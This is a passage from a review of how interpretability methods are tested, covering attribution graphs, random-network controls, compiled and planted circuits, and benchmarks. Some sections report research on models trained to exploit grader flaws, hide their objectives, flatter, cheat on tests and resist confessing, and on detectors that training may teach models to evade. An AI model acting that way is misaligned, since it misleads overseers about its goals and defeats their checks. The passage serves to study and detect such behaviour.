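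The team also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changes in general. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became less accurate with every further layer, so an account of a long chain of steps is less trustworthy than an account of any single step.

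Other researchers can now check the method. Anthropic open-sourced its tools, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire.

### Where the labels come from

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection, arguing that the graphs make sense only because people supply the categories, labels and groupings. They borrow the idea of an "inscription error", in which researchers impose their own concepts on a system and then treat them as discoveries.

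Ameisen and colleagues' work offers some support for this. They found twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, so anyone who labels a group of them "say 'during'" is adding a category that is not in the transcoder. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example is specifically about Texas law and government, which has little to do with finding a capital. The researchers did not measure whether their groupings were coherent and left readers to judge.

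The swap answers part of the objection. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running the tests, and calling some features "California" could not have made Claude say "Sacramento". An arbitrary grouping would probably have produced nonsense. The labels are therefore accurate enough to predict the effect of this change, but many other groupings might have passed the same test. If the researchers had left the law feature out of the Texas group, or added one for cowboys, the answer might well have been the same.

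Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blind comparison. In a blind comparison, one group could label the features and another, seeing only the labels, could predict what each intervention will do.

### Full understanding or useful tools

By late 2025, researchers who had spent years on these methods disagreed about what to aim for. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a bug by printing a program's values a few at a time. With a debugger, the programmer can look directly at the program's internal state and see at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and argues that developers who know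 why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working.

Gao's main evidence comes from a new kind of model, which he and his colleagues train with most of the connections between parts fixed at zero, so that each neuron interacts with few others. In these weight-sparse models, they can explain behaviours about as complicated as the name task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers that attention heads work with). Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and it leaves out the neurons. The weight-sparse circuits also pass a stricter faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over text of all kinds. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences very similar to the ones they were testing, which left the model with more of the information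 it needed.

This is impressive progress on intelligibility, but in models that researchers built to be easy to interpret. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison with GPT-2 harder, and thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in a weight-sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. On the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise, every existing interpretability technique scores zero. Gao sees this as a reason for optimism, because the field can measure its progress and has plenty of room to improve.

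Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds numbers on circles, now thinks researchers should judge interpretability by how much it helps with practical tasks. His team at Google DeepMind had tried sparse autoencoders on one such task, detecting harmful requests, and found that a linear probe did better on unfamiliar examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, whose weights researchers fit to labelled examples. Keller and Eisenmann describe another probe, which told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, but neither probe explains how its model works.

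One critic replied to Gao's post that full human understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. Looking up the relevant detail for each question would not be enough either, because being sure of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. The critic had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found both in GPT-2 small, in a task that takes one sentence to describe. The critic's argument is the best one against the ambitious goal because it rests on the results of trying to reach that goal.

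Another reader defended Gao by pointing out a weakness in practical tools. Training a model to avoid setting off a detector may teach it to hide what the detector is meant to catch. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to correct the cause instead.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the automatic system that graded its answers. One flaw was that the system favoured recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model said "Chocolate". The researchers found features that represented the grader's flaws and were active in every assistant conversation, even when the flaws were irrelevant. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". However, the researchers' attribution graph showed that most of the influence towards "Chocolate" came from elsewhere,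 through a tendency that training had apparently built in directly. A detector for the features would have helped catch the problem, but anyone who relied on it alone would have misunderstood why the model said "Chocolate".

In the same work, the team warned that its methods were not ready to certify that a model is safe. Finding no dangerous reasoning would be only modest evidence that the model had none, since the team could easily have missed it. That limitation affects both approaches. Tests can show that a practical tool catches known problems, but ruling out unknown ones would require a fairly complete explanation.

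Most claims from 2026 are narrower than Gao's ambition. In July, Keller and Eisenmann concluded that existing methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. In October, Goodfire argued that language models' neurons are interpretable, applying the prediction test to when a neuron fires, not to what the model says. In December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, adopting much the same standard as Nanda. Detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words relies on prediction, and tracing it to its cause usually requires intervention, but neither requires explaining the whole model.

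## Testing interpretability methods where the answer is known

Researchers can't look up whether a circuit or a feature's label in a language model is right, but they can try the same method on systems they already understand. They need one test where the thing the method looks for is present and another where it is absent. They need the second test because a method that produces a plausible explanation for every network will sometimes produce the right one, and so can pass the first. Jonas and Kording used the 6502 microprocessor for the first kind of test, and CASP uses protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. For neural networks, researchers have had to build both kinds of test themselves.

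### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Because of a statistical mistake, the standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs. A scanner divides the brain into many small volumes, and the software tests each one. If it tests 1,000 volumes and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass even when there is no real effect. Researchers can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

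*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. The equivalent of a dead fish is a network with the usual design but random parameters, which has learned nothing. In one experiment, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model. They trained a linear probe on the activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the probe did better than guessing.

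A probe can work on a random network because the network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it. A sentence containing "wonderful" produces different activations from one containing "dreadful", and the probe can learn to use the difference. All the learning takes place in the probe, as it did in the decoder of Brunton and colleagues' digital sphinx.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

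p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means a network with no learned mechanism would rarely score this well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this with 100 randomised copies. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, but much of that information is already in the words, so finding it with a probe isn't evidence that the network computed it. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and it did clearly better on the last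 layers than on the same layers of the random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar", because a real mechanism can still have several incompatible explanations. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is at 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, as does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help. But forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, so the correct explanation must include both neurons. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until someone finds those interventions.

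### Features in random networks

Researchers often have language models label the features from a sparse autoencoder. They score each label by how well a model can use it to judge where the feature is active in other passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on randomised copies. The labels often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

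The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so the scores did carry some information. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, and a label such as "the word Tuesday" predicts such a feature very well. In the trained networks, features depended less on particular words in later layers. The score therefore measures whether a label is accurate, but an accurate label may describe something the network never learned.

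*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200, which is exactly the structure sparse autoencoders assume. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%, so an autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations well without finding most of the features that make them up.

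The researchers also tested partly random autoencoders on real language models. In one version, they fixed the direction of each feature at random values. In another, they did the same to the pattern of inputs that activates each feature, and in a third they only kept the directions close to random ones. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making precise edits to what a model says, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Training still adjusted the rest of each autoencoder, and in one version the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, it would be hard to tell from the scores alone which autoencoders had been free to learn their features.

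### Compiling a program into a network

Planting a whole mechanism is harder than planting features. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does it without any training, by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things transformers can do. An operation that acts on each word or letter separately becomes a block of ordinary neurons, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

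One of their programs calculates the share of letters so far that are x. A block of neurons marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The compiled network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share. A researcher can run a circuit-finding method on this network and compare the circuit it finds with the program. Lindner and colleagues liken interpretability without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

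Results on Tracr networks may not carry over to trained networks, which are much messier. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that it has no superposition, because each value is stored in its own place. A method could do well by exploiting these properties. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to turn Tracr weights back into programs, and it reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly. They attribute this success to the simple form of the weights, so there is little reason to expect the same with GPT-2.

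Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer numbers. A compressed network for sorting was almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer followed the program exactly. The original network had a separate activation for each position an item could take in the sorted list, while the compressed network seemed to use a single number instead. Compression made the network more like a trained one, but the program was no longer a reliable description of how it worked.

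### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues answered the objection by training ordinary networks to carry out known circuits. They did this in three steps:

1. They assigned each step of a program to a particular part of the new network.
2. They ran the network on two inputs and moved the activations of one part from one run into the other. They did the same with the matching step of the program, and adjusted the weights until both gave the same output.
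3. They moved the activations of parts with no assigned step in the same way, and penalised the network if its output changed.

Earlier researchers had used a version without step 3, but Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned parts then still affected the answers. They released 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The weights were distributed much as in an ordinary trained network. When the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected were removed, the effect on accuracy also matched that in an ordinary network more closely than it did in Tracr's networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses networks of this kind.

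The known answers are imperfect. When the researchers set the activations of unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them, the output of some networks changed. They concede that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers distrust zeroing.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison had not separated the two, because it relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand and might have got wrong. But part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the circuits were planted. Several of its rivals use gradients, which measure how much a slight change in an activation would affect the output, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues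 suspect that this came from training the networks until they followed the circuits perfectly.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark meant to set a common standard for such comparisons. It has a public leaderboard and, like CASP, a test set that competitors can't see. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and Wang and colleagues' name task, and uses four ordinary language models. The correct circuits in these models aren't known, so the benchmark tests how closely circuits of various sizes match the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit for the name task.

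Three teams entered circuit-finding methods in a competition on the benchmark later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists their results alongside those of standard methods. The methods below are all versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once.

| Method | Finding the known circuit (1 is best) | Matching GPT-2 on the name task (0 is best) |
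|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps between the two | 0.81 | 0.03 |

A score of 0.81 for the known circuit means the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it 81% of the time. The best competition entries scored 0.02 for matching GPT-2, but have no score for the known circuit.

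The two columns rank the middle methods differently. Using average activations gave a slightly better score on the known circuit but a far worse match to GPT-2's behaviour. The match may be worse partly because the benchmark tests it with activations from another input, which favours methods that also use them. With only one known circuit, the difference between 0.73 and 0.78 may also be noise. Still, a nearly perfect match to a model's behaviour does not guarantee that a method will find the right connections.

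The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular concept. The best method learned the location from examples chosen for the purpose, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. In the competition, one team improved on the earlier results with more flexible, non-linear methods. These methods are worth running on random networks, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which methods of this general kind produced explanations even for random networks.

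### Testing without an answer key

Knowing the answer can also make a test misleading. Jonas and Kording could say what their groups of transistors did only because they already understood the chip. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, worries that researchers in this position may credit a method with a discovery that came from their prior knowledge. Researchers who test only on simple, well-understood systems may also end up with methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expected.

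Lindsay therefore proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks whose algorithms nobody knows. Such a network works more like a brain than a microprocessor does, so it is a fairer test. Researchers can record and change everything in it, so they can't blame a failed explanation on parts they didn't record. Some methods are hard to test this way, though. The analysis of brain rhythms is one example, because most artificial networks don't have rhythms.

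When the correct answer isn't known, Lindsay grades a method by what researchers can do with its results. From lowest to highest, the grades are for results that nobody can interpret, results that offer only a vague intuition, results that suggest a specific experiment, and results that such an experiment confirms. For example, suppose a network reads handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures.

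This standard is good for deciding whether a method is useful, but less good for deciding whether an explanation is the only correct one. In the network with neurons A and B, an experiment on A alone would have confirmed the circuit that leaves out B.

### Blind audits

Another way to stop researchers from being guided by the answer is to hide it from them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others ran an auditing game, a blind test in which teams look for something that someone else has trained into a model. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams detected it.

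Blinding the teams makes this more convincing than if they had found an objective they already knew about. But four teams are too few to compare many tools, and nobody can repeat the test after learning the answer. AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They trained four copies with each behaviour, in different ways, and then trained all 56 copies further to keep them from disclosing it.

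Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent, could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from another AI | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from another AI | 53.2% |
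| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from another AI | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, but slightly lowered it for models given the more effective training against confessing. The tool meant to make models honest did harm because it often led them to admit faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

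Some tools did better in simpler tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These models beat other interpretability methods at extracting secrets. In AuditBench, they were among the best tools that examine a model's internals, but they did worse than the best prompting tools. One reason for such gaps is that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more out of the same tool.

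Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and a wrong guess only uses up one of the agent's ten chances. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Adding some unmodified models, and allowing the agent to report that it had found nothing, would make the test more like a real audit.

### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

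The more a planted mechanism resembles natural ones, the more a success on it supports claims about them. AuditBench tested an agent on the same 14 behaviours planted in different ways. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training. If the method of planting matters this much, success on planted behaviours is a poor guide to how often an auditor would catch one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural behaviours may be harder to detect, because the narrow training used to plant behaviours leaves a small, readable trace in a model's activations.

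Tests on known circuits are also limited because a method that finds the single circuit in a planted network may fail on a network that has several. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks so that nothing outside the circuit could affect the answer, but GPT-2 has backup heads, and Chen and colleagues found that many small sets of its connections can each do the name task. These tests are most useful for identifying bad methods. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest models. This is probably right in most cases, but the unusually small gradients show that a method can also fail because of how the circuit was planted.

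Finding a planted mechanism is evidence that a method can find mechanisms of that kind, but a claim about a particular natural mechanism still needs experiments on the network that contains it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits measured in auditing games carry over to naturally occurring behaviour. It tests explanations of such behaviour with counterfactual experiments, and scores a tool by how much better an AI predictor does with it than without it. The ground truth in these experiments is what the model actually does, so researchers don't have to plant anything.

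## Which tests of understanding carry over to trained networks

Of the systems described so far, only the 6502 clearly passes all six tests of understanding. Each row of the table covers one account of one system, so Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model fails the description test because they did not know about ion channels, even though biologists have since mapped the channels in detail. "Not applied" means that nobody seriously attempted the test.

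| Account | Description | Prediction | Intervention | Replacement | Construction | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse: the 1952 equations | Failed | Passed | Disputed | Not applied | Not applied | Passed |
| 6502: the engineers' account | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Worm: the wiring diagram | Disputed | Failed | Passed for touch | Not applied | Not applied | Passed for touch |
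| Worm and fly simulations | Not applied | Passed for fly vision | Not applied | Not applied | Disputed | Not applied |
| Protein folding: AlphaFold2 | Not applied | Passed | Not applied | Not applied | Not applied | Failed |
| Small network that adds on circles | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed for most neurons | Not applied | Passed |
| Language models: single behaviours | Passed | Disputed | Passed for some steps | Failed | Not applied | Disputed |

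Some of these passes are worth much more than others, because each test has loopholes that let people pass it without understanding the system.

### Description and prediction

Every trained network passes the description test. A stricter version might require a complete list of a network's meaningful parts, such as features, but researchers disagree about what belongs on it. The list gets longer or shorter depending on how they set up a sparse autoencoder, and one broad feature on a short list may split into several narrow ones on a longer list. Many researchers assume that a true list exists and that they have not found it yet. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists can divide an animal into organs, cells or molecules, and none of these divisions is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would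 judge a list by how much it helps with a particular purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

If they are right, completeness alone is worth little. An autoencoder can produce a long list of features for a network that nobody understands. *Evaluating Explanations* compares researchers who count and sort features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

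An explanation passes the prediction test if someone can use it to forecast what the network will do with new inputs. But anyone can forecast a network's output perfectly by running a copy of it, which no biologist can do with a worm. Accuracy should count only if the forecaster works from the explanation and cannot run the network. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they reasoned from their explanation that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if both names in the prompt appeared twice. It did, but their explanation did not account for why GPT-2 still usually got the answer right.

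A second trained model that predicts the first is no better evidence of understanding than a copy of the first. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that a model's accuracy tends to give scientists the illusion that they know the causes. One example is aircraft wing design, where the mathematical models work well but the scientists who develop them admit that they cannot explain them. Other experts disagree and point to the equations of fluid flow. Shiffrin and colleagues answer that these equations become immensely complicated in real turbulence, and that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels. ARC's mechanistic estimates are an attempt to predict a network's behavior without testing it, and so far they work only for very small or untrained networks.

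### Intervention and replacement

The intervention test requires a forecast of what will happen when someone changes part of the network. Interpretability researchers have had their clearest successes here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions that a pattern of activations should meet before anyone says that it represents something. Applied to Claude's features for Texas, they are:

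- Information: someone can tell from the activations whether the prompt involves Texas.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at the task.
- Misrepresentation: researchers can transplant activations and make the model mistake one state for another.

A linear probe checks only the first condition. Lindsey and colleagues met the third when they replaced Claude's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California and Claude answered "Sacramento". All three conditions concern what a pattern stands for, so a researcher could confirm them without knowing how Claude gets from a state to its capital.

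People can also know how to control a device without knowing its mechanism, and they easily confuse the two kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who may ask "How does this work?" without wanting to hear about radio waves. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is similarly useful for controlling a network. To show that they understand more than how to control it, researchers would have to predict the effect of a change unlike the ones that led them to their explanation.

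Nanda and colleagues applied the replacement test by building substitutes for 433 neurons from their explanation. Ameisen and colleagues built a substitute for the neurons of an 18-layer model, but it did much worse, and they trained it rather than writing it from an explanation. A trained substitute can pass the test even when the explanation is wrong, because it can learn to make up for the mistakes, as the digital sphinx's decoder made up for having the wrong animal's brain.

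A replacement test can also mislead if the network performs well without the replaced part. GPT-2 has backup heads that compensate when its name movers are removed, so a substitute for the name movers that did nothing would have seemed to work almost perfectly. Researchers who report a successful replacement should also try a useless one and check that it fails.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer also match the network's activations there. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm could give the same totals as one that uses the Clock algorithm, but its intermediate values would not match.

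### Building a cell without understanding it

Training builds a working network automatically, so the construction test is only meaningful if a person writes the network, or an equivalent program, from the explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe a large-scale version in which people would use an "intermediate language" to write code that directly builds a network to recognise images or play Go, with no training. Nobody had such a language in 2019, and handmade curve detectors are only a small step towards one. A handmade network can also use a different method from the trained one, as ARC found when it wrote a better solution to one of its AlgZoo puzzles without explaining the trained network.

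Biologists have built a living cell while knowing little about many of its genes. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) wanted to make a bacterium simple enough that they could work out what every gene does. They started from a synthetic copy of a natural genome with 901 genes and designed a smaller one using existing knowledge and limited experimental data. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments were unchanged. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

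The team then relied more on trial and error. They inserted pieces of DNA at random into the genomes of many cells, disrupting different genes in different cells, and recorded which cells survived and kept growing well. This revealed many genes that a cell can live without but needs in order to grow robustly. Some essential jobs can also be done by either of two genes, so a cell survives losing either one but not both, much as GPT-2 keeps working without its name movers. After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, Hutchison and colleagues had a living cell with 473 genes and a smaller genome than that of any independently reproducing cell found in nature.

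They could not assign a specific biological function to 149 of the 473 genes, almost a third. For 84 of these, they knew roughly what kind of protein the gene makes, for example that it transports something across the membrane, but not what it transports. The functions of the other 65 were completely unknown. Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues reported in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026) that the functions of about 15% of the cell's protein-coding genes were still unknown. They predicted functions for about a quarter of these, partly by comparing AlphaFold's predicted structures with the structures of known proteins.

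The cell passes the construction test, but its makers did not reach their own goal of knowing what every gene does. Random disruption and selection produced a working set of genes, much as training produces a working set of weights. The failure of the first design was more informative about the state of biology, because it showed that a list of essential genes based largely on existing knowledge was wrong in most parts of the genome.

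### Newton's dice

The intelligibility test requires an account of the network that a person can reason from. Lindsay observes that neuroscientists rarely state what kind of understanding they are after, but that it is usually a simplified story about how a system transforms information. The explanations that one network adds numbers on circles and that another gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas are both stories of this kind.

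A person can reason fluently from a wrong explanation, though, and even experts may not notice. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was most probable. According to Shiffrin and colleagues, he calculated the right answer but explained it incorrectly. His explanation would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

Anyone who wants to test an account of a network should try it on variants of the task. For the account of GPT-2's name task, sentences that repeat both names reveal flaws that an ordinary check on sentences similar to the originals would have missed.

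### Easier experiments, shorter-lived subjects

Networks are much easier to experiment on than animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point. They compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. Randi and colleagues, by contrast, had to combine results from 113 worms. A researcher with a network can run two identical copies on the same input with one activation changed, and any difference in the output must come from that change. Controls are also easy to run, such as randomising a copy's weights or trying a useless substitute.

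These advantages make the tests easier to run, but they do not settle which mechanism an experiment has revealed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face the same recurring difficulties when inferring mechanisms from observations. A trained network, like an animal and unlike the 6502, has no designer's blueprint that researchers could use to check whether they got the mechanism right.

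Networks also go out of date. White and colleagues' map is still useful 40 years later because worms born today have nearly the same wiring. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku about five months after the model's release, and Anthropic has since released several newer generations of models. An explanation of one model is much more useful if it carries over to the next. There is some evidence that networks trained in different ways learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and better. But the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and the Clock and the Pizza show that two similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

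People also rarely use a language model by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an AI system may combine a model with tools, repeated reasoning steps or other models, and that an explanation of the model alone may not explain what the system does.

### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people should look for a compact account of a network in the code that specifies it and how it learns, rather than in its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and even people with full access to them cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

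Lillicrap and Kording think this follows from what the network has learned. They hold that people can meaningfully understand something only if it has a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go. The everyday world is probably even harder to describe compactly, because much of what people know about it is unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that recognises objects as well as a person does has to store many such facts. When other researchers tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and a person could not read the result.

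The recipe for a trained network is compact. It consists of the network's architecture, the objective that training rewards, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. Lillicrap and Kording add that the recipe is more useful than the weights for making changes, because people can alter it and train a network for a different task. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

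Lillicrap and Kording also consider the hope for a useful description at an intermediate level. Physicists cannot track every atom in a gas, but they can predict a lot from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

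The main problem with their argument is that a recipe does not specify what a particular network has learned. The 50 versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model shared a recipe but predicted different behavior for some neurons. OpenAI knew CLIP's full recipe but needed experiments to discover that a paper label could make the network misclassify an apple. The recipe is also not very compact if it includes the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, asks whether scientists are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of their description of vision. It also suggests that networks that perform well may share essential properties, which would allow a shorter description than the weights.

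Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger against the idea that everything a network does can be described briefly than against the idea that one of its mechanisms can be explained. Someone can understand how a library's catalogue works without having read the books. Claude's procedure for finding a state's capital might likewise be simple, even though the list of states and capitals has to be stored too.

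Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) later made a more ambitious case for studying training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They propose a theory called learning mechanics, which would use the basic equations of training to predict broad, measurable properties of networks. They write that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", because researchers know the equations and can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to understand because so many quantities interact.

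Researchers already have pieces of such a theory. One is a rule relating the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to the batch size, which is how many examples the network processes before each adjustment. If engineers double both and make half as many adjustments, training often follows nearly the same path. Another is a method for scaling a network's settings with its width. Wider networks normally need a lower learning rate, but this method keeps the best rate almost constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. These results do well on the prediction and intervention tests, but they explain the training process rather than the trained network.

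Simon and colleagues say their theory cannot yet predict from first principles how quickly a model improves as it grows, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think the two fields need each other. For example, interpretability researchers assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and a theory of training might establish when this is true. It might also explain why networks that learn to add so often place numbers on circles. Researchers would still have to look inside a given network to find out whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

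### Standards for an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, proposes standards for choosing between competing explanations of the same network. They were responding to a case in which two teams had published seemingly valid explanations of the same model that contradicted each other.

Their standards have two stages, and in the first an explanation must meet four conditions to count as mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues' account of the name task in GPT-2 small is a good test case because other researchers have examined it closely.

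| Condition | What it requires | The name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not the software around it | Met |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | Met, since attention heads are real components |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | Met |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes, with no unexplained gaps | Doubtful |

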